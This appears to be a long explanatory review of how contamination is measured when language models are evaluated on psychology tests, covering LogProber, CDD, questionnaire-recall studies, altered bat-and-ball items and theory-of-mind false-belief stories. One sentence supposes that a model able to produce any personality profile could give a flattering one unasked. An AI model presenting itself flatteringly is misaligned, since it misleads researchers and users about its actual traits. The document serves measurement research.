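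Researchers could learn more from correct citations if they also asked models about unpublished studies. A model can't have been trained on a paper that isn't out yet, so if it names the right laboratory, it must have inferred the answer from the topic or from clues in the materials. If it named the right laboratory for 10% of unpublished experiments and 12% of published ones, researchers would have little reason to attribute the 12% to memory.

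## How can exposure be measured when the training text is secret?

Researchers can look for signs of memory without asking a model anything, for example by checking how well it predicts a passage word by word. A memorized passage is much easier to predict than a new one. They can also test recall directly, by hiding a word or asking for the text of a particular item. Neither approach requires the training text, though some versions need more access to the model than developers usually give.

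### LogProber

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *Assessing Contamination in Large Language Models*, introduced a method for short texts such as psychology questions. Most earlier methods need more text than a psychology test contains. One compares how well a model predicts a test's items in their published order and in shuffled orders. This can work for a benchmark with hundreds of items, but Frederick's original Cognitive Reflection Test has only three questions. Three questions can be ordered in six ways, so a model that had never seen the test would still predict the published order best about one time in six.

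The new method, called LogProber, starts with the *log-probability* of each word piece in the question. This is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that piece after processing the pieces before it. A probability of 1, meaning the model was certain, gives a log-probability of 0. A probability of 0.1 gives about −2.3, and lower probabilities give lower values.

LogProber then keeps a running total of these values from the start of the question. If the model has memorized the question, the total falls over the first few words, while many continuations are still possible, and then stays almost level because the model predicts nearly everything that follows. For a new question, the total keeps falling. Yax and colleagues illustrate this with the opening line of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, where the total levels off early, and a paraphrase of the line, where it falls more steadily.

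LogProber summarizes the curve's shape in a single number, the Safe Score, which is the logarithm of the area between the curve and zero. A score below 1 (an area below about 2.72) counts as likely contamination.

Here are two invented questions of six word pieces each:

| Word piece | Memorized: log-probability | Memorized: running total | New: log-probability | New: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
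| 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −4.0 | −9.5 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −11.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −14.5 |
| 6 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −16.5 |

Adding up the running totals, dropping the minus sign and dividing by the number of word pieces gives the area:

- memorized question: 11.2 / 6 = 1.87, and log(1.87) = 0.62
- new question: 60.0 / 6 = 10.0, and log(10.0) = 2.30

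Only the memorized question scores below 1.

Yax and colleagues also include a sorting step, which they describe in two ways. In their main description, they sort the running totals, which does not change the area because the numbers have the same sum in any order. In their pseudocode, they sort the individual log-probabilities from lowest to highest before adding them up. In the example, this raises the new question's score from 2.30 to 2.41 but leaves the memorized question's score at 0.62, because its values are already in that order. Anyone comparing scores between studies would need to know which version each study used.

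LogProber measures how confidently a model predicts the wording of a question, because a confident answer can come from reasoning. Many models will predict "8" as the next character in 17817817817817 with near certainty, although this exact question is unlikely to have been in their training text. The wording of a question is much harder to work out. The words "A bat and a ball" don't imply that a sum of money comes next, so a model that confidently predicts one has probably seen the question before. Questions with a repeating pattern are a partial exception, because a model can predict the later digits of 178178178 from the earlier ones. Yax and colleagues report that in practice such questions still score higher than memorized ones, because their curves take longer to flatten.

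### Training a model on the test

Yax and colleagues tried the method on Llama 1 7B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. They compared seven classic items from the bat-and-ball family (three by Frederick and four that other researchers added later) with seven new items with the same structure. In one new item, a scarf costs €210 more than a hat and the two together cost €220. The average score was −0.40 for the classic items and 2.64 for the new ones.

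Memory may not be the only reason for this large difference. The new items could also be harder to predict. One is about bitcoin where the classic version is about the stock market, and another contains the typo "40hours". A better test keeps the questions the same and changes what the model was trained on.

So they fine-tuned the model on the new questions. They mixed ten copies of each question into 52,000 ordinary training examples and went through the whole set three times, so each question appeared 30 times. When they trained the model to predict both the questions and their answers, its average score on the new questions was −0.83, compared with 2.98 without this training.

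They also trained the model on only part of each item. In answer-only training, the model still receives the question, but the software adjusts the model's parameters only for errors in predicting the answer. This training raised the model's accuracy on the new items, but LogProber did not detect the training. In question-only training, LogProber flagged the items, but accuracy did not rise.

The question-only result shows that a model can memorize a test's wording without doing better on the test. The answer-only result is more worrying for anyone testing a chatbot, because developers often fine-tune chatbots this way. If a developer's fine-tuning data included the bat-and-ball question, a model could learn "five cents" from it without getting better at predicting the question. A high Safe Score is therefore decent evidence that the model did not memorize the question's wording, but it does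 not rule out training on the answer.

Thirty exposures in a short, final stage of training are also a lot. A vignette that appeared in a single article, years before the end of a model's training text, would leave a much weaker trace, if any. Yax and colleagues did not test whether LogProber can detect training on questions that only resemble the test item. LogProber probably can't detect much of what models learn from review articles and forum threads, which often describe an item without quoting it.

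### Confidence, repetition and rare words

The main alternative for short questions is to examine the model's answers. CDD (Dong et al., 2024) has a model answer the same question many times and treats a lack of variety as a sign of contamination. This doesn't require log-probabilities, but a model that is good at a task will also tend to give the same answer every time.

Yax and colleagues compared the two methods on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They fine-tuned a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 100 copies each of 100 test questions and kept another 100 questions out of training. LogProber distinguished the two groups. CDD flagged both, even when the researchers trained on neither. CDD did much better on a set of programming problems, where models are less sure of their answers, but still did worse than LogProber. LogProber's overall accuracy in these experiments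 was above 98%.

The comparison favours LogProber because the researchers trained the model on complete questions and answers. They expect CDD to do far better after training on answers alone. They also note that the Qwen model was released after MMLU, so Alibaba's own fine-tuning could have included the answers. Some of CDD's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct detections.

Using both methods narrows down the explanations. If only LogProber flags an item, the model has probably learned the question but not the answer. If only CDD flags it, the model either learned the answer in fine-tuning or is good at the task. If both do, the model may have memorized the whole item, or it may know the question and have worked out the answer. If neither does, Yax and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that the model was not contaminated on that item. That conclusion is too strong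 for psychology tests, because a model might have learned that a question is a trick, or roughly how people tend to respond, without memorizing the wording or settling on one answer.

Other probability methods have performed worse. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey of detection methods, covers two of them. One measures how predictable a text is overall. The other averages the probabilities of only the least likely words, on the theory that a text the model has never seen will contain more words with very low probabilities. According to the survey, both were close to random at telling which texts from the Pile had been used in training.

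The difference from LogProber's results may be due to repetition. Most passages in a large web collection occur only a few times, whereas the new items appeared 30 times in Llama's training and the classic ones probably appeared in hundreds of places. If so, these methods are best suited to the most famous items and least suited to a vignette from one specialist paper. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* also warns that Wikipedia texts may be hard to predict because they describe recent events, not because the model hasn't seen them. The bitcoin question could have a similar problem.

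### Checking the data behind Centaur

The first version of LogProber measured the flattening differently, by fitting a curve to the running total:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here x is the position in the question, A is the depth at which the curve levels off, and B is how quickly it reaches that depth. A memorized question has a small A and a large B. On Llama 1 7B, log B averaged 3.38 for the classic items and 0.37 for the new ones.

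In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used this version to check a much larger collection. They built Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Their main claim was that Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than the specialised models cognitive scientists had designed for particular tasks. This result would be less impressive if Llama had already memorized the experiments.

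For each experiment, they fitted the curve to the text up to the first participant's choice and treated a log B of 1 or more as possible contamination. They found no evidence of it.

This result is limited evidence against exposure. Binz and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the experiments by hand, keeping close to the original instructions but simplifying some of them, so most of the exact text probably did not exist when Meta trained Llama. A model could have learned from dozens of articles how people usually behave in a famous gambling task and still predict a new description of the task poorly. The check also stopped at the first choice, so it did not test whether Llama remembered any of the participants' data, which were available online because the researchers included only experiments with public data. Finally, the threshold came from a test on short arithmetic puzzles with a model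 a tenth of the size.

A comparison within the study is more informative. Binz and colleagues scored each model by its average prediction error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) on participants it had not been trained on. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58. The specialised models scored 0.56, but only on the experiments that had such a model, so their average is not directly comparable with Llama's. Anything Llama had learned from the psychology literature was also in Centaur, so that knowledge alone can't explain why Centaur scored better than Llama. It could explain part of Centaur's advantage over the specialised models, which are not trained on text. On 24 of the 32 tasks that had a specialised model, Llama predicted people's choices better than that model even before the training on Psych-101. It may have used information about those tasks from its training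 text, or the participant's earlier choices, which were included in its input.

### Asking for the items

LogProber needs log-probabilities for the question, which many companies don't provide for their chatbots. Han and colleagues needed only ordinary chat access for their study of personality, values, moral and dark-traits questionnaires. They gave the models five tasks:

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
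|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given its number (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a definition of the trait |
| Supply a missing word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | no good baseline |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Say how many points each response earns (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
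| Choose the response that earns a requested score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that the popular questionnaires are strongly contaminated. Their evidence is good for GPT-5. They had another language model grade how closely the items each model wrote out matched the originals, from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar), and GPT-5 averaged 5.74 on the 44-item personality questionnaire. Most of the other models scored below 2 on it, which suggests that the typical model could not reproduce the items.

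The typical model may still have remembered the items. To write out item 17, a model has to know the order of the items as well as their wording. This may be why GPT-5 scored only 0.31 on the moral questionnaire, about the same as the baseline of 0.30, even though it supplied 81% of that questionnaire's missing words.

Refusals make some of the figures unreliable. Han and colleagues left refusals out of the similarity scores, and several models refused most requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a nearly perfect 0.95 on the moral questionnaire, but it refused 97% of the time, so that score comes from about three replies out of 96. GPT-4o's score on the same questionnaire comes from a single reply.

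The evidence that popular questionnaires are more contaminated is also mixed. The papers behind the personality and values questionnaires have more citations (12,560 and 7,087) than those behind the moral and dark-traits questionnaires (4,226 and 3,369). Some items are easier to approximate than others, so each questionnaire's average similarity has to be compared with its own baseline. With that baseline subtracted, similarity is highest for dark traits (0.05), the least cited questionnaire, followed by personality (0.04), values (−0.04) and moral concerns (−0.13).

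The missing-word task has a similar problem. Models supplied 57% of the missing words in the values questionnaire and between 31% and 35% in the others. Items in the values questionnaire describe a person's goals, and the missing word can sometimes be guessed from the rest of the description. If an item is about someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, a reader could guess "money" without having seen the item before. Even models near the bottom of the ranking got about 41% of these words right. Han and colleagues suggest using such low scores as a rough baseline, but warn that low-scoring models may be contaminated too. Newly written items in the same style would give a better baseline.

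The last three tasks are better evidence of understanding than of memory. Someone who can match "reserved" to extraversion without having seen the questionnaire can also work out that agreeing with that item should lower the extraversion score. The prompts made this easier by naming the trait, listing the responses and telling the model to reverse the scoring where necessary.

In the figures that Han and colleagues report for the 21 models, the share of missing words a model supplied correlates only weakly (about −0.23) with its error in hitting a requested score. The correlation should be strongly negative if hitting the score depended on remembering the questionnaire. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B supplied the fewest missing words, 18%, but its average error was 0.12, almost as low as GPT-5's. Poor results can mislead too. On the personality questionnaire, Llama 3.1 405B's average error in assigning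 points was 2.25, which is worse than guessing and close to the 2.4 that would result from scoring every item backwards, so Llama had probably misunderstood the task.

The ability to produce a requested score still matters, because a model that can give any personality profile on request could also give a flattering one without being asked, whether or not it remembers the items.

### Recall in Lithuanian

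Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found far less recall. They had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires in Lithuanian, each time playing an employee with specified traits such as age and job, and compared the answers with those of 263 real employees. They gave each model a quality score from 0 to 1 for how well it reproduced the human data, including the spread of answers and the correlations between items.

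To find out whether the better models were relying on memory, they asked for 65 of the items in two ways. One prompt gave the model the questionnaire's name and the item's number, and the other gave it the preceding item. A reply counted as recall if its edit distance from the published Lithuanian text was at most 30% of the text's length.

The best result among the 37 models was 4.7%, and 22 models recalled nothing. The rank correlation between recall and the quality score was −0.04. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that word-for-word memory does not explain which models did well.

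That conclusion seems right, but the correlation adds little support. With 37 models, its 95% interval is roughly −0.36 to 0.29, and most of the models are tied at zero. The low recall rates are stronger evidence, because a model's score can't come from text it can't produce. But the GPT-5.4 and Claude models usually replied "I don't know", which could mean either that they had no memory of the item or that they were cautious about reciting text. This study counts those replies as no recall, whereas Han and colleagues would have left them out.

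Looking for the Lithuanian wording may also miss exposure to the English original. When asked for an item, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 reasoned at length in English and began to list the questionnaire's original English items, but it could not give the Lithuanian versions. Across items, models' average answers to the Lithuanian and English versions were also strongly correlated (0.89). A model that had learned about the questionnaire in English could probably use that knowledge in Lithuanian, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge they can't rule this out.

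Remembering the items would not have helped much with this task, because a model had to reproduce how answers vary between employees, and the text of a questionnaire does not show that. There is also no sign that models remembered the employees' answers. On the item "I don't like changes", the researchers compared each model's answers for 30 simulated employees with the real employees' answers, and the correlation averaged 0.05.

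Both questionnaire studies are consistent with the strongest models being able to recite famous English questionnaires and few models being able to recite obscure translations. To confirm this, researchers would have to give the same models the same questionnaire in English and in translation, and count refusals the same way.

### Choosing a method

The choice often depends on what access a researcher has. Combining methods helps most when they miss different things.

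| Method | What it can detect | What it misses or confuses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training text | Copies of an item, and rewordings if the search compares meaning | Whether the model remembers what it was trained on | The training text |
| LogProber | Memorized wording of a question | Answers learned in fine-tuning; probably paraphrases and descriptions | Log-probabilities for the question |
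| Overall predictability, or the least likely words | At best, text repeated many times | Text seen only a few times; unfamiliar topics can look like unseen text | Log-probabilities for the text |
| Repeated answers (CDD) | Answers that hardly vary | Cannot separate memory from skill | Many answers to each question |
| Missing words | Memory for an item's wording | Words that a reader could guess from context count as memory | Ordinary chat |
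| Writing out an item | Memory for wording and order | Items the model refuses to give, can't place by number or knows in another language | Ordinary chat |
| Scoring responses or hitting a requested score | Ability to apply the scoring rules | Cannot separate remembered rules from reasoning | Ordinary chat |
| Naming the source | Knowledge of the paper | Items learned from pages that don't name the paper | Ordinary chat |

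## Do models still pass when a famous test is changed?

Researchers have altered many famous items, as with the prices in the bat-and-ball question. They keep familiar features, such as the characters, the objects and most of the wording, but change a detail that determines the answer.

Changing only surface details, such as names and objects, is a weaker test. Suppose a researcher rewrites the Sally-Anne story so that Priya leaves a key in a drawer and Tom moves it to a shelf while she is away. Remembering the original story and reasoning about Priya's belief both lead to the correct answer, that she will look in the drawer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines memorization as near-exact retrieval of earlier text, which typically works only if the wording has hardly changed. A model that passes the Priya story is doing more than that, but it may still be relying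 on the usual plot, in which the character looks where she left the object.

### Wason's cards and the absurd bat

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, published by Binz and Schulz in early 2023, reported the model's answers to 12 classic vignettes. Six answers were correct and the other six were mistakes that people commonly make, so all 12 looked human. Where a vignette had only two options, a right answer and the usual wrong one, Binz and Schulz added a third that people would be unlikely to pick.

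GPT-3 chose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem and gave the tempting wrong answer to all three of Frederick's questions. But it solved the psychologist Peter Wason's card selection task, which most people get wrong. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one face and a number on the other. The solver must say which cards need to be turned over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other.

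- A: turn it over, because an odd number on the back would break the rule.
- K: leave it, because the rule covers only vowels.
- 4: leave it, because the rule holds whatever letter is on the back.
- 7: turn it over, because a vowel on the back would break the rule.

Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. Binz and Schulz then changed the order of the cards to 4, 7, A and K, which doesn't change the correct answer, and GPT-3 chose A and K.

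This failure is odd if GPT-3 had memorized the solution, because "A and 7" was still the right answer. Its first answer may have depended on the exact text of the puzzle, as rote memory often does, or been partly luck. Both answers also fit a crude rule such as "A and whichever card comes last", but two answers aren't enough to show that GPT-3 followed one.

Binz and Schulz also changed the bat-and-ball question so that the bat cost a dollar more "than the bat". GPT-3 still answered ten cents. This is weak evidence of memory, because many readers would take the second "bat" for a misprint, and GPT-3 also answered ten cents to the classic version. A change to the cab problem gives stronger evidence. In the classic version, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and people tend to ignore those figures when they judge the colour of a cab in an accident. GPT-3 got this version roughly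 right. When it was asked instead for the probability that the cab was black, it answered 20%, although the city had no black cabs.

Binz and Schulz thought their vignette results were hard to interpret, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included the same scenarios or similar ones.

### New questions on an old pattern

Later models stopped making most of these mistakes, even on previously unpublished questions. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, wrote 150 new questions, 50 modeled on each of Frederick's three. In one, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents. The researchers gave the questions to a series of OpenAI models and to 455 people.

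| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

A memory of "five cents" is no help with the potato and the camera. A memory of "ten cents" doesn't produce 40 cents either, so even GPT-3's mistakes were more than quotation. (Some of the new questions stay close to the original. At least two use $110 and $100, so that the answer is $5.)

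Part of the improvement came from writing out the solution before answering, which ChatGPT-3.5 did in 97% of its replies and ChatGPT-4 in 85%. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right.

It could have learned the pattern from similar questions. Every question of the bat-and-ball type has the solution

cheaper item = (total − difference) / 2

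and a model that has seen enough worked examples could apply this without any general tendency to resist tempting answers. Hagendorff and colleagues showed how quickly that can happen by putting solved examples in front of each question. With two examples, GPT-3's accuracy on questions about machines making widgets rose from 2% to 92%. With seven, its accuracy on questions about things that double every day rose from 12% to 92%. The bat-and-ball type took 30 examples to go from 0% to about 78%. Learning from a prompt is different from learning in training, but the researchers accept that ChatGPT's training probably included enough such questions to matter.

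They also wrote 50 questions with a false premise, such as one asking where a whale's gills are (whales have none). GPT-3 spotted the error in 18% of them, ChatGPT-3.5 in 74% and ChatGPT-4 in 88%. People spotted it in 26%. Similar questions in the training text are less likely to explain these scores, because the errors concern unrelated subjects and no formula covers them. A model might have learned a general habit of checking premises, but that is close to what the questions are meant to measure.

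### Kosinski's stories, Ullman's changes

The same problem arose in the dispute over false-belief tests. Kosinski expected that language models had been trained on the classic stories, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new ones in August 2021. That was before the models' training cutoff, but too late for the stories to have been copied much. Half involved a mislabeled container, and half involved an object that someone moves while its owner is away. In the spring 2023 version of the paper, GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. Marcus and Davis had already objected that the models might have memorized the answers.

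Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed one story of each kind. In the first, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and it gave the right answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. When Ullman made the bag out of transparent plastic, so that anyone could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95%.

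Two stories are more informative than one because they separate three ways of answering:

| How a model might answer | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what Sam can see | Chocolate (right) | Popcorn (right) |
| Gives the usual answer to such stories | Chocolate (right) | Chocolate (wrong) |
| Always names the real contents | Popcorn (wrong) | Popcorn (right) |

Ullman made eight changes in all, four to each story. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. (For the transparent version, Ullman replaced the basket with a glass chest.) After each change, the character should know the truth, but GPT-3.5 went on predicting a false belief:

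| Change | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Chest | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | Basket | 97% |
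| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

Strictly, if Sam can't read, Sam should have no idea what is in the bag, so neither food is a good answer to that question. The question about Mark is the clearest of the eight because Mark put the cat in the box himself, so answering it requires no knowledge of glass or of how people see.

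Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 probably had nothing like theory of mind, and argued that a few failures should outweigh a high average. In the same way, if a machine solved easy multiplication problems but failed on 213 × 261, that would suggest it had memorised the easy answers instead of learning to multiply. Ullman also thought researchers should stay sceptical of later models that pass the altered stories, because people judge whether something has a mind partly by how it produces its behaviour.

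One result also shows how unstable these answers were. When the transparent-bag story ended instead with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, which Ullman traced to an accidental double space in the prompt. If one extra space can reverse an answer, a single pass or failure is weak evidence about a model's abilities.

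Kosinski made a similar point in a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Kosinski noted that Ullman had selected only two of the 40 tasks, and that failing a few stories doesn't show that a model can't solve others, or how many it can solve. This is a fair point about how often models fail, but one clear failure can still count against the claim that a model has a general method, if the altered story tests that method fairly.

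### How often do the changes matter?

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, extended Ullman's changes to Kosinski's whole set, producing 183 test examples from the 40 stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. On the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 scored:

- 97.5% on Kosinski's original false-belief stories;
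- 83.3% when someone tells the owner about the move;
- 68.8% when the question is about the person who moved the object;
- 0% when the containers are transparent;
- 0% when the object is on the containers instead of in them.

An older model, davinci-002, did much better on some of the altered stories, scoring 66.7% for transparent containers and 71.4% for "on". This may not reflect better reasoning, because the right answer in all four kinds of altered story is the object's actual location. A model that ignored beliefs and always named that location would score 100%. Davinci-002 did worse than GPT-4 on the original stories, as one would expect if it tended to name the actual location. A high score on the altered stories alone is therefore no better evidence of theory of mind than a high score on the original ones.

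Shapira and colleagues compared 15 models on six theory-of-mind datasets, including the false-belief stories. One model reached 96% on questions about the feelings of moving shapes. On stories about tactless remarks, the best model answered every question correctly for only 27% of the stories, below the 30% achieved by always giving the most common answer. They concluded that the models had some theory-of-mind ability but relied heavily on shortcuts.

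They also suggested reasons for the failures that have little to do with memorizing Sally-Anne. People seldom write stories in which a character looks at a transparent bag and correctly identifies its contents, so a model trained to continue text will predict a more surprising continuation. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, which may lead a model to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that no longer matters.

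*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a retitled and much changed version of the original paper, added three control versions of each story, in which the character should hold a true belief. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, or the label is correct, or a cousin has told her what is in the bag. Kosinski also swapped "popcorn" and "chocolate" in all four versions, to catch models that preferred one of the words. This made eight versions with two questions each, and a model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve one task.

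The scores fell sharply. Davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model, went from solving 90% of the tasks to solving 20%. A later release of GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-old children. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the version published in the journal *PNAS*, has the same figures.

Some of the drop comes from the stricter scoring. If errors were independent, a model that answered each question correctly with probability *p* would solve a fraction *p*¹⁶ of the tasks. Solving 20% of them would require a *p* of about 0.90, and solving 75% about 0.98. So davinci-003 may have answered most of the questions correctly. But the controls still showed that its first score had depended on asking only about false beliefs.

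### What a transparent container tests

GPT-4 did well on most of Kosinski's controls but failed every one of Shapira and colleagues' stories about moved objects in transparent containers. Kosinski's controls are more explicit. If Sam opens the bag and looks inside, the reader hardly has to infer that she knows about the popcorn, whereas with a transparent bag the reader has to realise that she sees through the plastic and recognises the popcorn.

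In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) spelled out these steps one at a time. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. GPT-4 had to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. It answered each story 20 times.

| What the story includes | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
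| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 clearly favored the label at first. Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, but adding that Anna recognizes the contents raised accuracy to 90%. Pi and colleagues argue that GPT-4 failed mainly because it didn't infer that someone who looks at the contents will recognize them. They also think GPT-4 was doing more than matching familiar patterns, because the added sentences didn't make the stories more similar to the classic ones.

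This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 had theory of mind, because the added sentence nearly gives the answer away. Merely mentioning "what is inside" may help too, since the version in which Anna visualizes the contents reached 56%. As Pi and colleagues acknowledge, knowing that people recognise what they look at is arguably part of theory of mind. But the experiment counts against a simple memory account, because a model that was only repeating the usual ending would have kept choosing the label.

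People also often fail the altered stories, although the changes have been called trivial. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave versions of Ullman's changes to 757 people, who failed on half of these versions. GPT models also did badly. The researchers could not tell whether people and models were following the familiar plot or overlooking the physics of transparent objects. A model's failure on an altered story is therefore hard to interpret without human results on the same story.

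In their main experiment, Strachan and colleagues compared published items with new ones that had the same logic but different content. People and models scored nearly perfectly on both the published and the new false-belief items. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new stories about tactless remarks, but it had also done badly on the published ones, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the difference. In a test of understanding hints, Meta's Llama 2 did better on the new items. Memory of the published wording therefore can't explain much of these scores, although models could still be relying on memory of the usual plot.

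Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that models do more than recall a stored answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models to detect separately what a character believed and what was true in the story. When the researchers changed the activity that the classifiers had identified, the models' answers also changed, including on other kinds of task. So the models represented both perspectives and used them, at least in the stories tested. They might still fail to update a character's belief when a container is transparent.

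### The Leiden study of reasoning models

Most of these results come from models that answered immediately. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) tested models trained to write out their reasoning before answering: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. The paper also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

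The models made only one error on Sally-Anne stories, when Grok-3-mini got a story wrong about what one character thinks another believes. They were nearly perfect on stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing. In a test with longer stories and more deeply nested beliefs, Claude got everything right with reasoning and 92% right without it.

For the altered stories, the Leiden researchers wrote a new example of each of Ullman's eight changes, since later models might have trained on the originals. Four replace the popcorn bag with other misleading labels or signs, such as a shoe box full of toys with "nike shoes" on it. The other four replace the cat with a flower. A reply earned full credit if the answer and the reasoning were both correct, and half if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself afterwards. The researchers give no scores for the story about the character who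 moved the flower. Averaging the others gives:

| Model | Labels and signs (8 questions) | Transparent containers (2) | "On" instead of "in" (2) | Phone call (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok-3-mini | 88% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 69% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

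These results are far better than GPT-3.5's on similar changes, but almost every model failed the same two stories. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back into the room. The flower is in plain view, so the expected answer is that Adu will look for it on the suitcase. Claude answered "chest" and, in its reasoning summary, described the story as "a classic false belief task".

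That looks like the influence of a familiar plot, but the story also has a flaw. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room, while the Leiden story never mentions Adu looking and ends by stating that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader might reasonably answer "chest", particularly when asked where Adu will *look for* the flower, since nobody has to look for something already in view. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how people read the story.

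Other questions have similar problems. In the sign story, Jake is driving to Leiden and comes to a sign he can't read. The question is which way he will turn, and a reader can only guess. GPT-5 got no credit on this question and R1 got half. Another question is whether it is true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, is delighted to find the box of toys. R1 went back and forth over whether his delight was part of the story or a claim to evaluate, so its confusion was about the question rather than about what Jake believes.

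De Haan and colleagues think the flower stories are hard because they require a mental picture of the room. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about Ullman's bag, that models which learn only from language have never seen a transparent bag. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and GPT-5 can process images, yet Claude did no better on the flower stories than R1, which works only with text. All four reasoning models also correctly answered at least one question about a see-through shoe box, in a story that mentions that you can see what is inside. As with Pi and colleagues' stories, models seem to do better when the text explicitly mentions seeing.

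### Does reasoning make the ability more robust?

The Leiden researchers attribute the gain from reasoning to *robustness*. They argue that the models could already solve such problems, and that reasoning helps them do so more reliably when the wording is distracting. In one example, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes the "nike shoes" label himself and then reads it. Claude, without reasoning, answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys in.

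This fits the robustness account, but asking "why?" may also have hinted that the answer was wrong. The comparison is also small, with only 14 scored questions, on which Claude earned 10 points with reasoning and 7 without. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify the effect, and that Claude with reasoning switched off is not the same as a model that never had this training.

Some of the earlier results they cite point the other way. On a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories, researchers had separated questions about false beliefs from questions about true ones, where the character knows where the object is:

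| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68.0% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

The three reasoning models had higher average scores than GPT-4o. But o1-preview and o3-mini did much worse when the character's belief was true than when it was false, while R1 was more balanced. A model that always predicted a false belief would score 100% when the belief was false and 0% when it was true, and o3-mini came fairly close to that. In o1-preview and o3-mini, reasoning seems to have strengthened the expectation of a false belief at least as much as it improved their tracking of what characters know.

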